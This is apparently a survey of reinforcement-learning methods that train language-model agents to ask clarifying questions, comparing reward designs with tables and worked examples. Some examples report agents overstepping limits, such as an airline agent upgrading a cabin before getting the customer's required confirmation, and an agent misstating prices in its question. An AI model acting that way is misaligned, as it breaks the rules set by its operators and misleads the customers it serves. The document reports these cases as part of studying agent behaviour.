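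All the trained methods start from a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned to copy the oracle. The two right-hand columns give the share of episodes in which the model asked exactly as many questions as the oracle and then named the right item.

| Method | Reward | Accuracy | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.486 | 78.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Never asks | 0.584 | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
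| Copies the oracle | 0.938 | 99.0% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The untrained model did worse than one that never asks because it used its questions badly. It asked in 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that did. Many of its questions were sales offers. In a separate development set, 234 of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions were offers, such as adding an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the shopper meant. Always asking one question earned 0.684.

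Neither GRPO nor ArCHer improved on the imitation-trained model it started from. Their typical mistake was to ask one question too few. In one development episode, a shopper asks about a jacket and there are eight candidates, five of them the same model of jacket. Asking about the brand leaves five candidates, and asking about left or right leaves two. The imitation-trained model and BACE then asked about top or bottom and found the jacket. GRPO and ArCHer guessed between the last two and got it wrong.

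One bad run lowered GRPO's average reward. The researchers ran GRPO with five random seeds, and in one run the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. That run finished at 0.881, so the other four averaged about 0.937, almost exactly where they began. Only about 9% of the training episodes need more than one question, so few groups of attempts show the benefit of asking a second, and none do once every attempt stops after one.

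GRPO often had little to learn from. In a full pass over 11,035 episodes it made between 38 and 66 updates, probably because the imitating model already got the same return on all four attempts at most episodes. GRPO's average reward on the development set was only 0.828. Judging by the figures, one of the five runs seems never to have asked a question there, although all five did on the test set. Khebour and Krishnaswamy do not explain the difference.

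ArCHer was still improving when training ended, so with more data it might have caught up. The researchers also had to fix several problems to make it work with a model of this size. For example, its policy kept writing item numbers instead of naming an attribute to ask about, which made more than half of its questions useless until the researchers restricted its choices.

### BACE: separating deciding from writing

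When one model both decides whether to ask and writes the question, correcting a bad decision also changes the weights that produce the wording. BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking) separates these tasks. At each turn, the imitating model, whose weights are frozen, writes one candidate question and one candidate answer. A smaller trained component, the chooser, estimates the future reward of each and sends the one with the higher estimate.

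The chooser also receives a belief, a list of the items still possible after the shopper's replies. A program updates the list by fixed rules. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fit the chooser on 150 episodes by trying two options at every point, answering immediately and asking one question before answering. This compares the options for each decision from the same starting point, as in CollabLLM. Reinforcement learning then trains the chooser on complete episodes, using the task reward.

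All five BACE runs finished at 0.940 or 0.941 and agreed on 2,481 of the 2,483 test episodes. But the lead over imitation is tiny. BACE asked the right number of questions and found the item in 27 of the 48 hardest episodes, compared with 23 for the imitating model, and in 157 of the episodes needing two questions, compared with 158. Training with BACE also took 18 to 19 hours on a graphics processor, on top of 3.3 hours for imitation training.

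A better case for BACE comes from a run where the imitating model trained only on real episodes, without the 18,600 synthetic ones that Khebour and Krishnaswamy had added to give it practice with several questions. That model earned 0.908 alone and 0.945 with a chooser trained on 2,000 episodes. The chooser more than made up for the missing examples, and it learned from final results, without an oracle to label every turn.

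More than 99% of the learned policy's decisions followed the rule "ask while more than one item is left", which a programmer could write in one line once the belief is available. The rule is nearly always right when the penalty is 0.1 per question. It would stay right at any penalty below 1 for two equally likely items that one question can separate, and at any penalty below about 0.58 for eight items that take three questions to separate. With a penalty of 0.1, this game therefore hardly tests whether a policy can weigh the value of an answer against the penalty for asking.

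Training was also less stable in short runs. The researchers repeated one such run four times with the same seed, and the final reward on the development set ranged from 0.712 to 0.932.

Freezing the model that writes the questions also has a drawback, because the chooser can only pick from what that model writes. In an episode with 39 candidates, BACE asked about left or right, then top or bottom, then left or right again. It was right to keep asking, but ten candidates still remained after these questions, and it guessed wrong. The imitating model solved the same episode with two better questions.

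Deciding whether to ask is easier in the game than in a real conversation. The list of candidates contains only one item when a reference is clear, so the model can decide from the list's length. An assistant in a real store would have to work out the candidates itself. The models trained with each method asked on almost every ambiguous test episode and on none of the clear ones, but we can learn little from this about whether they could recognize ambiguity without a list.

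The scripted shopper also answers every recognizable question exactly, one attribute at a time. BACE depends on this because it permanently removes from its belief every item that doesn't match a reply. If a real shopper misremembered the brand, BACE would remove the right jacket, and the chooser might stop asking once a single wrong jacket was left.

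## How can each question be given a reward of its own?

BACE rewarded a question only through the answer that eventually followed it. An information-gain reward scores the question as soon as the user replies. A program measures how well a model predicts something that matters, such as the correct answer, without the reply and then with it, and the difference is the question's reward.

Researchers were valuing questions by their possible answers before chat assistants were common. Rao and Daumé III (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked candidate questions about a written post by

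value(*q*) = Σ P(*a* | *p*, *q*) × U(*p* + *a*),

where *p* is the post, *q* the question, *a* a possible answer, and U a measure of how complete the post would be with that answer added. They had to average over possible answers because nobody had replied yet. During reinforcement learning a simulated user does reply, so a program can score the reply itself.

### A worked example

A user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table shows figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means the 2019 figure, which is 73,260. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* takes this example from PACIFIC. Its untrained model asked for "more context", the simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Its trained model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

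Suppose a scoring model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2 before the user names the year and 0.8 afterwards. The information gain is

log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

The rewards are in nats because the logarithms are natural. The request for more context leaves the probability at 0.2, so its reward is 0. A misleading reply that lowered the probability to 0.1 would make the reward −0.69.

Gains from successive replies add up. If one reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and the next raises it to 0.8, each earns 0.69, and the total is again 1.39. Splitting one good question into two therefore earns no extra reward.

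Three methods from 2026 apply this comparison to different predictions. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses the correct answer. *InfoPO*, by Kong, Zhang and colleagues, uses the agent's next action. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, uses a written statement of what the user wants.

| Method | Prediction compared with and without the reply | Model that makes the prediction | What the scorer must know |
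|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The correct answer | A frozen copy of the starting model | The correct answer |
| InfoPO | The agent's next message or tool call | The policy in training | Only the conversation |
| Deng and colleagues | The user's goal, written out in full | The policy in training | The goal |

### CIGAsk: the correct answer under a frozen model

CIGAsk scores a question *m* by

IG = log P₀(*y* | *h*, *m*, *u*) − log P₀(*y* | *h*, *m*),

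where *y* is the correct answer, *h* the earlier conversation, *u* the user's reply and P₀ the frozen model's probability. STaR-GATE similarly used an untrained model's probability of a reference answer, but it scored whole conversations. CIGAsk limits IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question about the year would earn 0.42.

The program then adjusts these rewards within each group of five attempts by subtracting the average for all the questions in the group and dividing by the standard deviation. Questions with above-average gains become more likely and the others less likely, even if the replies to them helped a little. This teaches the model which of its questions work best, but the adjusted rewards average zero, so they don't encourage asking in general. If only one attempt in the group contains a question, that question's adjusted reward is zero.

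A separate bonus supplies the push. It uses the dataset's labels for which queries are ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the model estimates that a query is ambiguous with probability *p*. Asking earns an average bonus of 0.3(2*p* − 1), and not asking earns −0.3*p*, so asking is better when *p* is above 1/3. If not asking about a clear query earned +0.3 instead of the 0 in the table, the threshold would be 1/2. The zero therefore encourages the model to ask more often.

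The main reward is the F1 overlap between the final answer and the correct one. The table shows how removing the other two rewards from the 7-billion-parameter version affected its results on PACIFIC.

| Rewards in addition to answer quality | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
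| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |

The bonus accounts for most of the asking. Information gain has a smaller effect on how often the model asks, but it improves the answers that follow. This improvement was larger in a 3-billion-parameter model, where F1 after asking fell almost to zero without information gain. The last column allows only a rough comparison because each version chose which queries to ask about, roughly 700 for the full method and 110 for information gain alone.

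The full method also asks many unneeded questions. It asks for clarification on 26% of clear queries. Because only about 16% of the 1,952 test queries are ambiguous, that amounts to about 430 questions on clear queries, compared with about 270 on ambiguous ones. How often it asks depends on the starting model. With Gemma 2 9B, the same method asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

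### Does the scorer have to be frozen?

When the researchers replaced CIGAsk's frozen scorer with the policy being trained, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. F1 was higher, at 0.744, when they used the bonus with no information gain.

A scorer that changes during training can undervalue a useful question. If the policy learns to assume 2019 whenever a user leaves out the year, it will already give 73,260 a high probability before the user replies. The reward for asking about the year then shrinks, although users who mean 2018 still need to be asked. The average training reward barely rose in that run, and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* blames this kind of drift.

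However, all of the paper's results come from a single random seed, so differences of several hundredths in F1 may partly reflect chance. For example, F1 was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1 and 0.736 with no bonus, and it is hard to see why a small bonus would do worse than both a bonus of 0.3 and none. The drop with the changing scorer is much larger, but Kong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues also score with the policy in training, and both report steady improvement. A frozen scorer may therefore matter for CIGAsk's recipe without being necessary in general.

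A more practical limitation is that CIGAsk, like ACT, needs ambiguity labels. PACIFIC includes them, but ordinary chat logs don't. The paper suggests estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers disagree, but the AmbigQA results showed that answers can also disagree because the model doesn't know the facts.

### InfoPO: the agent's next action

Kong and colleagues' measure doesn't need a correct answer. After the user replies with *u*, the agent takes its next action *a*, which may be a message or a tool call. The program then calculates how probable that same action was with and without the reply:

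*r* = (1/*L*) × [log π(*a* | *h*, *u*) − log π(*a* | *h*, no reply)].

Here *h* includes the question, π is the policy's probability and *L* is the number of tokens in the action. The program fills the place of the missing reply with the text "No information found." If the user says "2019" and the agent then looks up the 2019 column, the reply made that action more probable, so the question earns a reward.

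This helps most when every attempt in a group gets the same task reward, because GRPO learns from the differences between those rewards. Early in training, this happened in 31% to 42% of groups on UserRL's tasks and ColBench, and in 76% to 81% on τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks. Even when every attempt in a group fails, InfoPO can reward a good question in one of them.

The information-gain part of the update has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + e^(*s*/*T*)), where *s* is the standard deviation of the group's task rewards and *T* is a setting. The fraction is 1/2 when all the task rewards are equal and falls toward zero as they spread out, so the model learns mostly from task success when success differs between attempts.

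Across 13 scores from the three benchmarks, InfoPO raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 0.267 to 0.455, while the best of the other training methods reached 0.410. For Qwen3 4B, the average rose from 0.326 to 0.481, compared with 0.416 for the best alternative. The averages mix different scales, and about a third of the 7B model's total comes from the task that consists of clarifying vague requests. But InfoPO also did well on other tasks. For example, the 7B model completed 42.6% of ColBench's programming tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best alternative.

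On UserRL's tasks and ColBench, the models first took more turns and later took fewer. On UserRL's tasks, the information-gain rewards became concentrated in the first few turns, as one would expect if the models were learning to clarify the request before acting on it. Computing each action's probability a second time made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

### Deng and colleagues: belief about the user's goal

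Deng and colleagues train a separate small model, which they call a clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles retail and airline requests. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks one question or stays silent. A question earns

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(*g* | *h*, *m*, *u*) − log P(*g* | *h*)],

where *g* is the user's goal written out in *L* tokens and P is the clarifier's own probability. Silence earns zero.

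By Bayes' rule, the bracketed difference equals the logarithm of how many times as likely the reply is from a user with this goal as from users in general, provided asking the question doesn't itself change the prediction. In the earlier example, the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 means the reply was four times as likely from a user with this goal. A question gets almost no reward if almost any user would give the same reply.

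In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones and put any difference on a gift card. Before any question, the average log-probability per token of this goal is −3.26. Asking the customer to confirm the gray sneakers lowers it slightly, to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking for the payment method gets the gift card number and raises the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65.

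This calculation treats every token equally, so the reward can favor a question about a long detail over one about a short detail that matters as much. A long gift card number may take up many tokens and the shoe size only one or two, but an error in either would spoil the exchange.

Unlike CIGAsk's information gain, this reward can teach a model when to ask, because staying silent is one of the options compared in each group, and a question with a negative reward ranks below it. The training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and a simulated user that refuses to answer vague questions. With a more accommodating simulated user, the clarifier had learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else.

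The clarifier has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 500 retail conversations. The table shows its effect on an 8-billion-parameter agent in 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The success rate is the average of the retail and airline rates.

| Help given to the agent | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Clarifier trained on a judge's rating of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
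| Clarifier trained on P(*g* \| *h*, *m*, *u*) alone | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Clarifier trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| User states the whole goal at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The agent succeeded less than one time in five even when the user stated everything at the start, so better questions could help only a little. The trained clarifier came close to that success rate with few questions.

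Deng and colleagues take the fourth row as evidence that the reward must subtract the prediction made before the question. But all the candidates in a group share the same conversation, so the subtracted term is the same for each and cancels when DAPO subtracts the group's average. The two rewards should differ in effect only if they treat silence differently, so either that difference or chance would have to explain the five-point gap.

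The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 percentage points across five agents, from 1.2 questions per task, but its figures for the individual agents average to 3.4. Most of this gain comes from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or fewer than three tasks out of 50, compared with 1.4 points on the retail tasks. Success rose for all five agents in both settings, which makes the gains more believable than their size alone would.

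### Uncertainty over tool arguments

A program can calculate the value of a question more directly when the possible actions are known. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) assigns probabilities to the tool calls an agent might make and to the values of their arguments, such as a date or a phone number. If a user asks the agent to call "Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, only one tool call fits the request, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

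They value a question by how much it is expected to raise the probability of the most likely call:

EVPI(*q*) = E[maxᵢ P(*cᵢ* | reply)] − maxᵢ P(*cᵢ*),

where *cᵢ* is a possible call. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Since the agent will make the most likely call, this is the expected increase in its chance of making the right one.

Suppose a flight could be on any of four dates and in either of two cabins, with all eight combinations equally likely. The agent now has a 1/8 chance of booking the right flight.

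| Question | Chance of the right booking afterwards | EVPI | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which date? | 1/2 | 0.375 | 1.39 |
| Which cabin? | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| Which cabin, once the date is known? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Information gain gives the cabin question the same score before and after the date is known. EVPI gives it a score four times as high after the date is known, because the answer then settles the booking. Like any score computed only one exchange ahead, EVPI undervalues early questions that prepare for later ones.

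The method subtracts a penalty from EVPI for asking again about the same argument. It stops asking when the best remaining question has too little value relative to the probability of the current best call. Used without training, the method raised coverage on ambiguous tasks by 7% to 39% over other approaches and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

Suri and colleagues also use the uncertainty estimates to weight rewards in GRPO. On When2Call, a test of when to call a tool, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 36.5% to 65.2% and a 7-billion-parameter model from 36.7% to 62.9%. Those figures alone don't show how much ordinary GRPO would have improved the models.

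The belief can be inaccurate because the method assumes that the arguments are independent and that every possible value of an unspecified argument is equally likely. Someone booking a flight for a Saturday wedding probably wants to arrive on Friday, but the method would give every date the same probability.

### Rewarding questions against a written rubric

Another approach is to list in advance what a model should ask about, instead of measuring its predictions. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a language model to remove details from a complete question and write a rubric listing them. For example, a medical question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The rubric lists the age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the heart trace.

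During training, a judge model reads each message and applies these scores:

| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer given too early | −2.0 |
| Question that covers no rubric item | −0.8 |
| Question that covers some items | +0.8 |
| Question that covers every item | +1.0 |
| Final turn: correct answer | +1.0 |
| Final turn: wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Final turn: still asking | −2.0 |

The rubric scores what the model asks, so a simulated user's mistaken reply doesn't lower the score for a good question. Information gain depends on the reply, and in CIGAsk a reply that contradicts the hidden intent can make a useful question look harmful.

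The fixed scores can reward unnecessary questions. If the program adds them up over a conversation, four questions that each cover one item earn 3.2, while one question that covers all four earns 1.0. As written, the rule also gives 0.8 to a question about an item the user has already supplied. Information gain would give such a question little or no reward, because the reply adds nothing new.

Zhao and colleagues do measure that fault in testing. Their redundant-question rate is the share of conversations in which the model asks an unneeded question after settling every rubric item. They also measure coverage, which is how often the model settles every item before it answers. They report that accuracy, coverage and efficiency improved after training.

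*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* objects that writing a rubric for every item doesn't scale. The objection seems too strong, since a language model writes the rubric in the same step that removes the details. But the approach needs a complete original question. It also assumes that every removed detail matters, and LHAW's benign items show that this isn't always true.

### Can a model gain information without improving the result?

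*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* objects that information gain ignores the task reward. How serious this is depends on how information gain is measured. Suppose the model asks whether the jacket is a gift, as in the earlier example, the user says it is for her sister, and the model's next message says that her sister will love it. The user's reply made that message much more probable, so InfoPO's measure would reward the question whether or not it helped with the task.

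CIGAsk would give the question almost no reward, because the reply doesn't help predict the size of the right jacket. But a reward tied to the correct answer can still fail to reflect how much a question matters. The next table scores answers as in the jacket example, +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and assumes that the model is right as often as its probability implies.

| Probability of the right answer | Information gain | Increase in expected task score |
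|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.02 → 0.08 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The first two replies have the same information gain, but the first improves the task score ten times as much. The third improves the score more than the second but has far less information gain. Because logarithms measure ratios, information gain rewards progress too much on questions the model will probably still get wrong.

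Kong and colleagues prove that some information is necessary. To pick the right one of *M* equally likely intents with an error rate of δ, a model needs a total expected gain of at least

log *M* − H(δ) − δ log(*M* − 1),

where H(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). With eight jackets and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 1.78 nats. The proof averages over the replies the user might have given, while the training program uses a fixed placeholder and averages over tokens, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the rewards in training. Nor does reaching the minimum guarantee success. A model could gain 1.78 nats about the sister and none about the jacket.

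The best experimental evidence for the objection comes from training InfoPO without the task reward.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Information gain only | Information gain and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, clarifying vague requests | 1.254 | 1.450 | 1.892 |
| Qwen3 4B, average | 0.326 | 0.319 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3 4B, clarifying vague requests | 1.660 | 1.512 | 1.862 |

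When trained on information gain alone, the larger model improved about a quarter as much as it did with both rewards, and the smaller model ended slightly worse than it started. The smaller model got worse even on the task of clarifying vague requests. But Kong and colleagues' separate checks suggest that when the task reward was also used, the highest-scoring turns were mostly targeted questions.

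Deng and colleagues' clarifier, however, was trained on information gain alone and still improved task success. Their reward measures progress toward the user's goal, whereas InfoPO's counts any change in the agent's behavior. Their clarifier also leaves tool calls to a separate agent whose weights stay fixed, so training can't damage that agent's other skills. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters more, but the objection seems most serious for rewards with no link to a correct answer or goal.

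Even information about the right goal can come too late. In one of Deng and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600 without saying whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked about the limit only after the agent had made the upgrade. The reply settled the ambiguity, and the price was acceptable, but the agent had already broken the rule that it must get the customer's confirmation first.

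*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proposes scoring a question by the expected task reward of acting after the reply, minus a penalty for asking. The assistant compares this score with the reward of acting now. It does this during the conversation and needs no training. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a method that chose questions by information gain.

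Using that value as a training reward would mostly mean returning to the rollouts described earlier, because the program would have to let the model act on each reply and score the result. Information gain requires only two probability calculations on a reply the program has already collected. It takes little enough computation to apply to every question, but it still needs a task reward or a known goal to favor information that helps with the task.

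## How are tool-using agents trained to ask the user?

An agent that uses tools can do harm before it asks anything. In Deng and colleagues' airline example, the agent had already upgraded the customer's cabin when the clarifier asked what the $600 limit covered. A chat assistant that guesses wrong can usually rewrite its answer, but an agent may be unable to undo a canceled order or a changed booking.

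In training, asking the user is one of the actions the agent can take. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a tool named `ask_user` alongside tools for searching code or web pages. At each step the agent writes its reasoning and calls a tool, and the tool's output is added to the history the agent reads at the next step. The output of `ask_user` is a simulated user's reply. As in *MIMESIS*, the training update is computed only on the agent's own words.

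An agent with tools can also look for the answer itself instead of guessing or asking the user. If it asks which file contains a bug, the user has to search code that the agent could have searched. The scorer usually checks what the agent did rather than what it wrote. In customer service, for example, a program checks the final state of the database, and in software repair, it runs the repository's tests on the changed code.

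### One order, with and without a question

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same customer-service task before and after training. A customer wants to swap the white wireless earbuds in an order for blue ones, provided the price doesn't rise above the $256.67 already paid. The customer also prefers earbuds without water resistance, but doesn't mention this. The shop's rules let an agent change the items in an order only once, and only after the customer explicitly agrees.

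The agent finds the customer by name and zip code, opens the order and looks up the product. Four blue versions are in stock.

| Battery life | Water resistance | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | splash-proof | $226.49 |
| 6 hours | splash-proof | $232.49 |
| 8 hours | none | $242.92 |
| 4 hours | splash-proof | $258.84 |

Before training, the agent chose the cheapest pair of earbuds and changed the order without asking. This was a sensible guess, because that pair matched the white ones in everything but color. The customer then asked for the pair without water resistance. The agent tried to change the order again, the database rejected the change, and the agent passed the customer to a human. The order still contained the wrong earbuds, so the attempt scored 0.

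After training, the agent made the same lookups but then listed three of the blue pairs and asked which one the customer wanted. The customer chose the pair without water resistance. The agent explained that the change would bring a refund of $13.75 and asked for a "yes". It changed the order only after getting it, and the attempt scored 1.

In the simpler question-answering tasks described earlier, guessing first and accepting a correction took fewer turns on average than asking, but with tool-using agents the correction came too late to help.

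The trained agent's question mistakenly left out the fourth blue pair, which cost too much anyway, and wrongly described the $242.92 pair as slightly more expensive than the white one. The agent gave the right figures in its next message, but its score would have been 1 even if it hadn't. The original benchmark could also fail an agent for not telling the customer something it was supposed to mention. Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement during training because they found it kept the model from learning the right tool calls.

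### Four kinds of reward

MUA-RL rewards only task completion. PPP, a method from Sun and colleagues, also rewards the agent for sparing the user effort and respecting the user's preferences. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train CLARITI to ask questions that users can answer and that are likely to matter for a software repair. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards questions that a judge model rates as good.

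| Method | What the agent can do | Main reward | Penalty for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL | Send a message or call a tool | Task success | None |
| PPP | Call `ask_user` or another tool | Task success, user effort and preferences | 0 to 0.5, depending on effort, plus any for ignoring preferences |
| CLARITI | Ask one batch of questions before another model starts work | Judged relevance and answerability | None directly |
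| SpeakRL | Ask, reply or call a booking tool | Format and judged quality of the question | None |

These projects use different tasks and models, so their scores don't show which reward is best. The fairest comparison comes from PPP, where Sun and colleagues trained the same model with different parts of the reward removed.

MUA-RL comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, and some of SpeakRL's researchers work at Amazon Alexa. Neither paper reports that the company involved trains a deployed assistant this way.

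### Rewarding task success alone

MUA-RL neither rewards nor penalizes questions, although each one uses up one of the 30 turns allowed. GPT-4o simulates the customer, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that a simple reward leaves the agent free to find its own way of working, and they expect such a reward to be harder to exploit than one for correctly formatted tool calls.

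Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on about 2,000 example conversations. In one, an agent at a university asks which contact details a student wants to update, then asks for the new phone number and confirms it before making the change. The table shows how each stage of training affected Qwen3 32B. The first three columns give success rates on τ²-Bench, and the last covers another benchmark, BFCL, using 200 tasks that leave out key information.

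| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 20.0% |
| Example conversations only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% | 20.0% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 30.0% |

The retail and airline gains probably overstate how well the training generalizes. Reinforcement learning used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. The paper gives the same counts for the full benchmark, and τ²-Bench revises those two domains. On telecom, which was new to the model, the full training added only 3.5 points.

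The last column is the closest measure of whether the agent asks for what it needs. Training on the example conversations raised this score by 8.5 points, while reinforcement learning alone did not change it. But reinforcement learning alone also did not improve scores on the ordinary tasks in BFCL, so the problem may have been unfamiliar tools rather than a tendency not to ask.

### Why the agent may never learn to ask

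A reward for success can encourage asking only after the agent has asked a question and it has worked. Suppose an agent asks a useful question in 2% of its attempts and completes the task in half of those. Only 1% of attempts then combine a useful question with success, and 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no such example. If the agent asked a useful question in half of its attempts, with the same success rate, only 10% of groups would lack an example.

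Some guesses succeed and become more likely. GRPO also discourages good questions when the attempt later fails. Long tasks make this worse because the agent has many chances to go wrong after it gets a useful reply. InfoPO's information-gain reward avoids part of the problem.

Before Sun and colleagues trained it, Seed-OSS 36B asked an average of only 0.10 questions per software repair task. They instead trained it on an easier task, finding the functions that a repair would need to change. When the request was vague, the untrained model already asked something in about half of those tasks. Its questions brought no improvement at first, but there were enough of them for reinforcement learning to find the ones that helped.

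The trained agent's habit of asking questions carried over to full repairs. On 100 repairs with vague requests, it asked 1.8 questions per task, and its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On the same repairs with precise requests, its success rate fell from about 56% to 53%, a difference of three tasks that could be due to chance.

Training on success can also produce too many questions if the model already asks often. In a preliminary test, Sun and colleagues removed the bonus and penalties for questions, and the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, only 51% of them good. With only the penalties, it asked 0.81 per task, 90% of them good. Adding the bonus raised the number to 1.10, with 93% good.

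### Charging for the user's effort

PPP trains agents on vague requests. A language model shortens software issues from an average of 194 words to 11, and GPT-5 Nano simulates a user who has the full version. The simulated user also sorts each of the agent's questions by how much effort it would take to answer.

| Effort | What the user would have to do | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Repeat something from the full request | +0.05 in total if every question is of this kind |
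| Medium | Think about it, then say "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Do extra work, such as reading documentation or code | −0.5 per question |

The full reward is the sum of this score, a score for task success, and a score for following the user's preferences. For example, one user wants one question at a time, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and a third wants no questions. Asking the third user anything subtracts 1 from the reward, the same amount that completing the task adds.

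A solved task with one medium-effort question therefore scores 0.9 if preferences don't affect the total, the same score as asking in the jacket example. The agent can ask any number of low-effort questions without a penalty.

The published formula then limits each total to between 0 and 1. An agent that fails the task after asking two high-effort questions would total −1, which the formula raises to 0, the same score as an agent that fails without bothering the user. The effort penalties therefore mostly affect attempts that at least partly succeed.

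The next table shows the results for finding functions from vague requests. F1 measures how well the agent's list matched the functions that needed changing. A session counts as low-effort only if every question was low-effort, and a wrong solution with no questions counts as high-effort.

| Rewards used in training | F1 | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
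| Success | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Rewarding success alone was enough to make the agent good at the task, and the other rewards made it easier to work with. The agent trained on success alone had the highest F1, although Sun and colleagues suggest that poor questions also make success less likely. On 100 web-research questions, the agent trained on the full reward scored 26.6%, compared with 25.5% for the agent trained on success alone, a difference of about one question.

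The PPP paper reports an average improvement of 16.7 points over strong baselines that include GPT-5, but that figure is the average gain over the untrained Seed-OSS model across six scores. Four of the six measure how the agent treats the user. GPT-5 scored 55.8 on finding functions, almost the same as PPP.

When requests were vague, the trained agent asked questions in every function-finding task and in 85% of the web-research tasks, but it still rarely asked when requests were precise. It also learned to investigate before asking. For example, a user reported a confusing error when removing a column from a table of time-series data. The agent spent 14 turns exploring the code and failed to reproduce the error, so it asked which sequence of operations had caused it. The user described the steps, and the agent fixed the bug.

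In one study, 33 people with programming experience worked on software issues with PPP, the untrained model or GPT-5, for a total of 300 sessions. Their average overall ratings were 3.75 for PPP, 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. PPP asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%. GPT-5 resolved 85% of the issues. PPP resolved 71% and the untrained model 70%, so PPP's higher ratings than the untrained model probably came from the way it interacted with participants.

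PPP also asked these participants more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, even though training penalized them. Some participants complained that its questions were too general or repetitive, or that it kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail. They could see the full issue and the correct fix, so ordinary users might have had even more trouble answering.

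### CLARITI: which details matter and which users can supply

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, with scores for the questions it asks. They decided against using task success as the reward because running a software agent for up to 30 steps per set of questions would take too much computation. The result also wouldn't show why a question had helped. CLARITI asks all its questions before the work starts. A simulated user answers from the full issue, and a separate agent then writes the code.

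The researchers studied 112 issues that expert annotators had rated as seriously underspecified to find out what software requests leave out. Two of the researchers sorted the annotators' notes into six categories of missing information, then checked 50 more issues and found no need for a seventh. An issue could fall into several categories.

| Missing information | Share of issues | Weight in the reward |
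|---|---|---|
| Error information, such as a stack trace | 65% | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | 37% | 0.184 |
| Software version or environment | 3% | 0.163 |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 12% | 0.143 |
| Expected behavior | 33% | 0.105 |
| External references | 15% | 0.065 |

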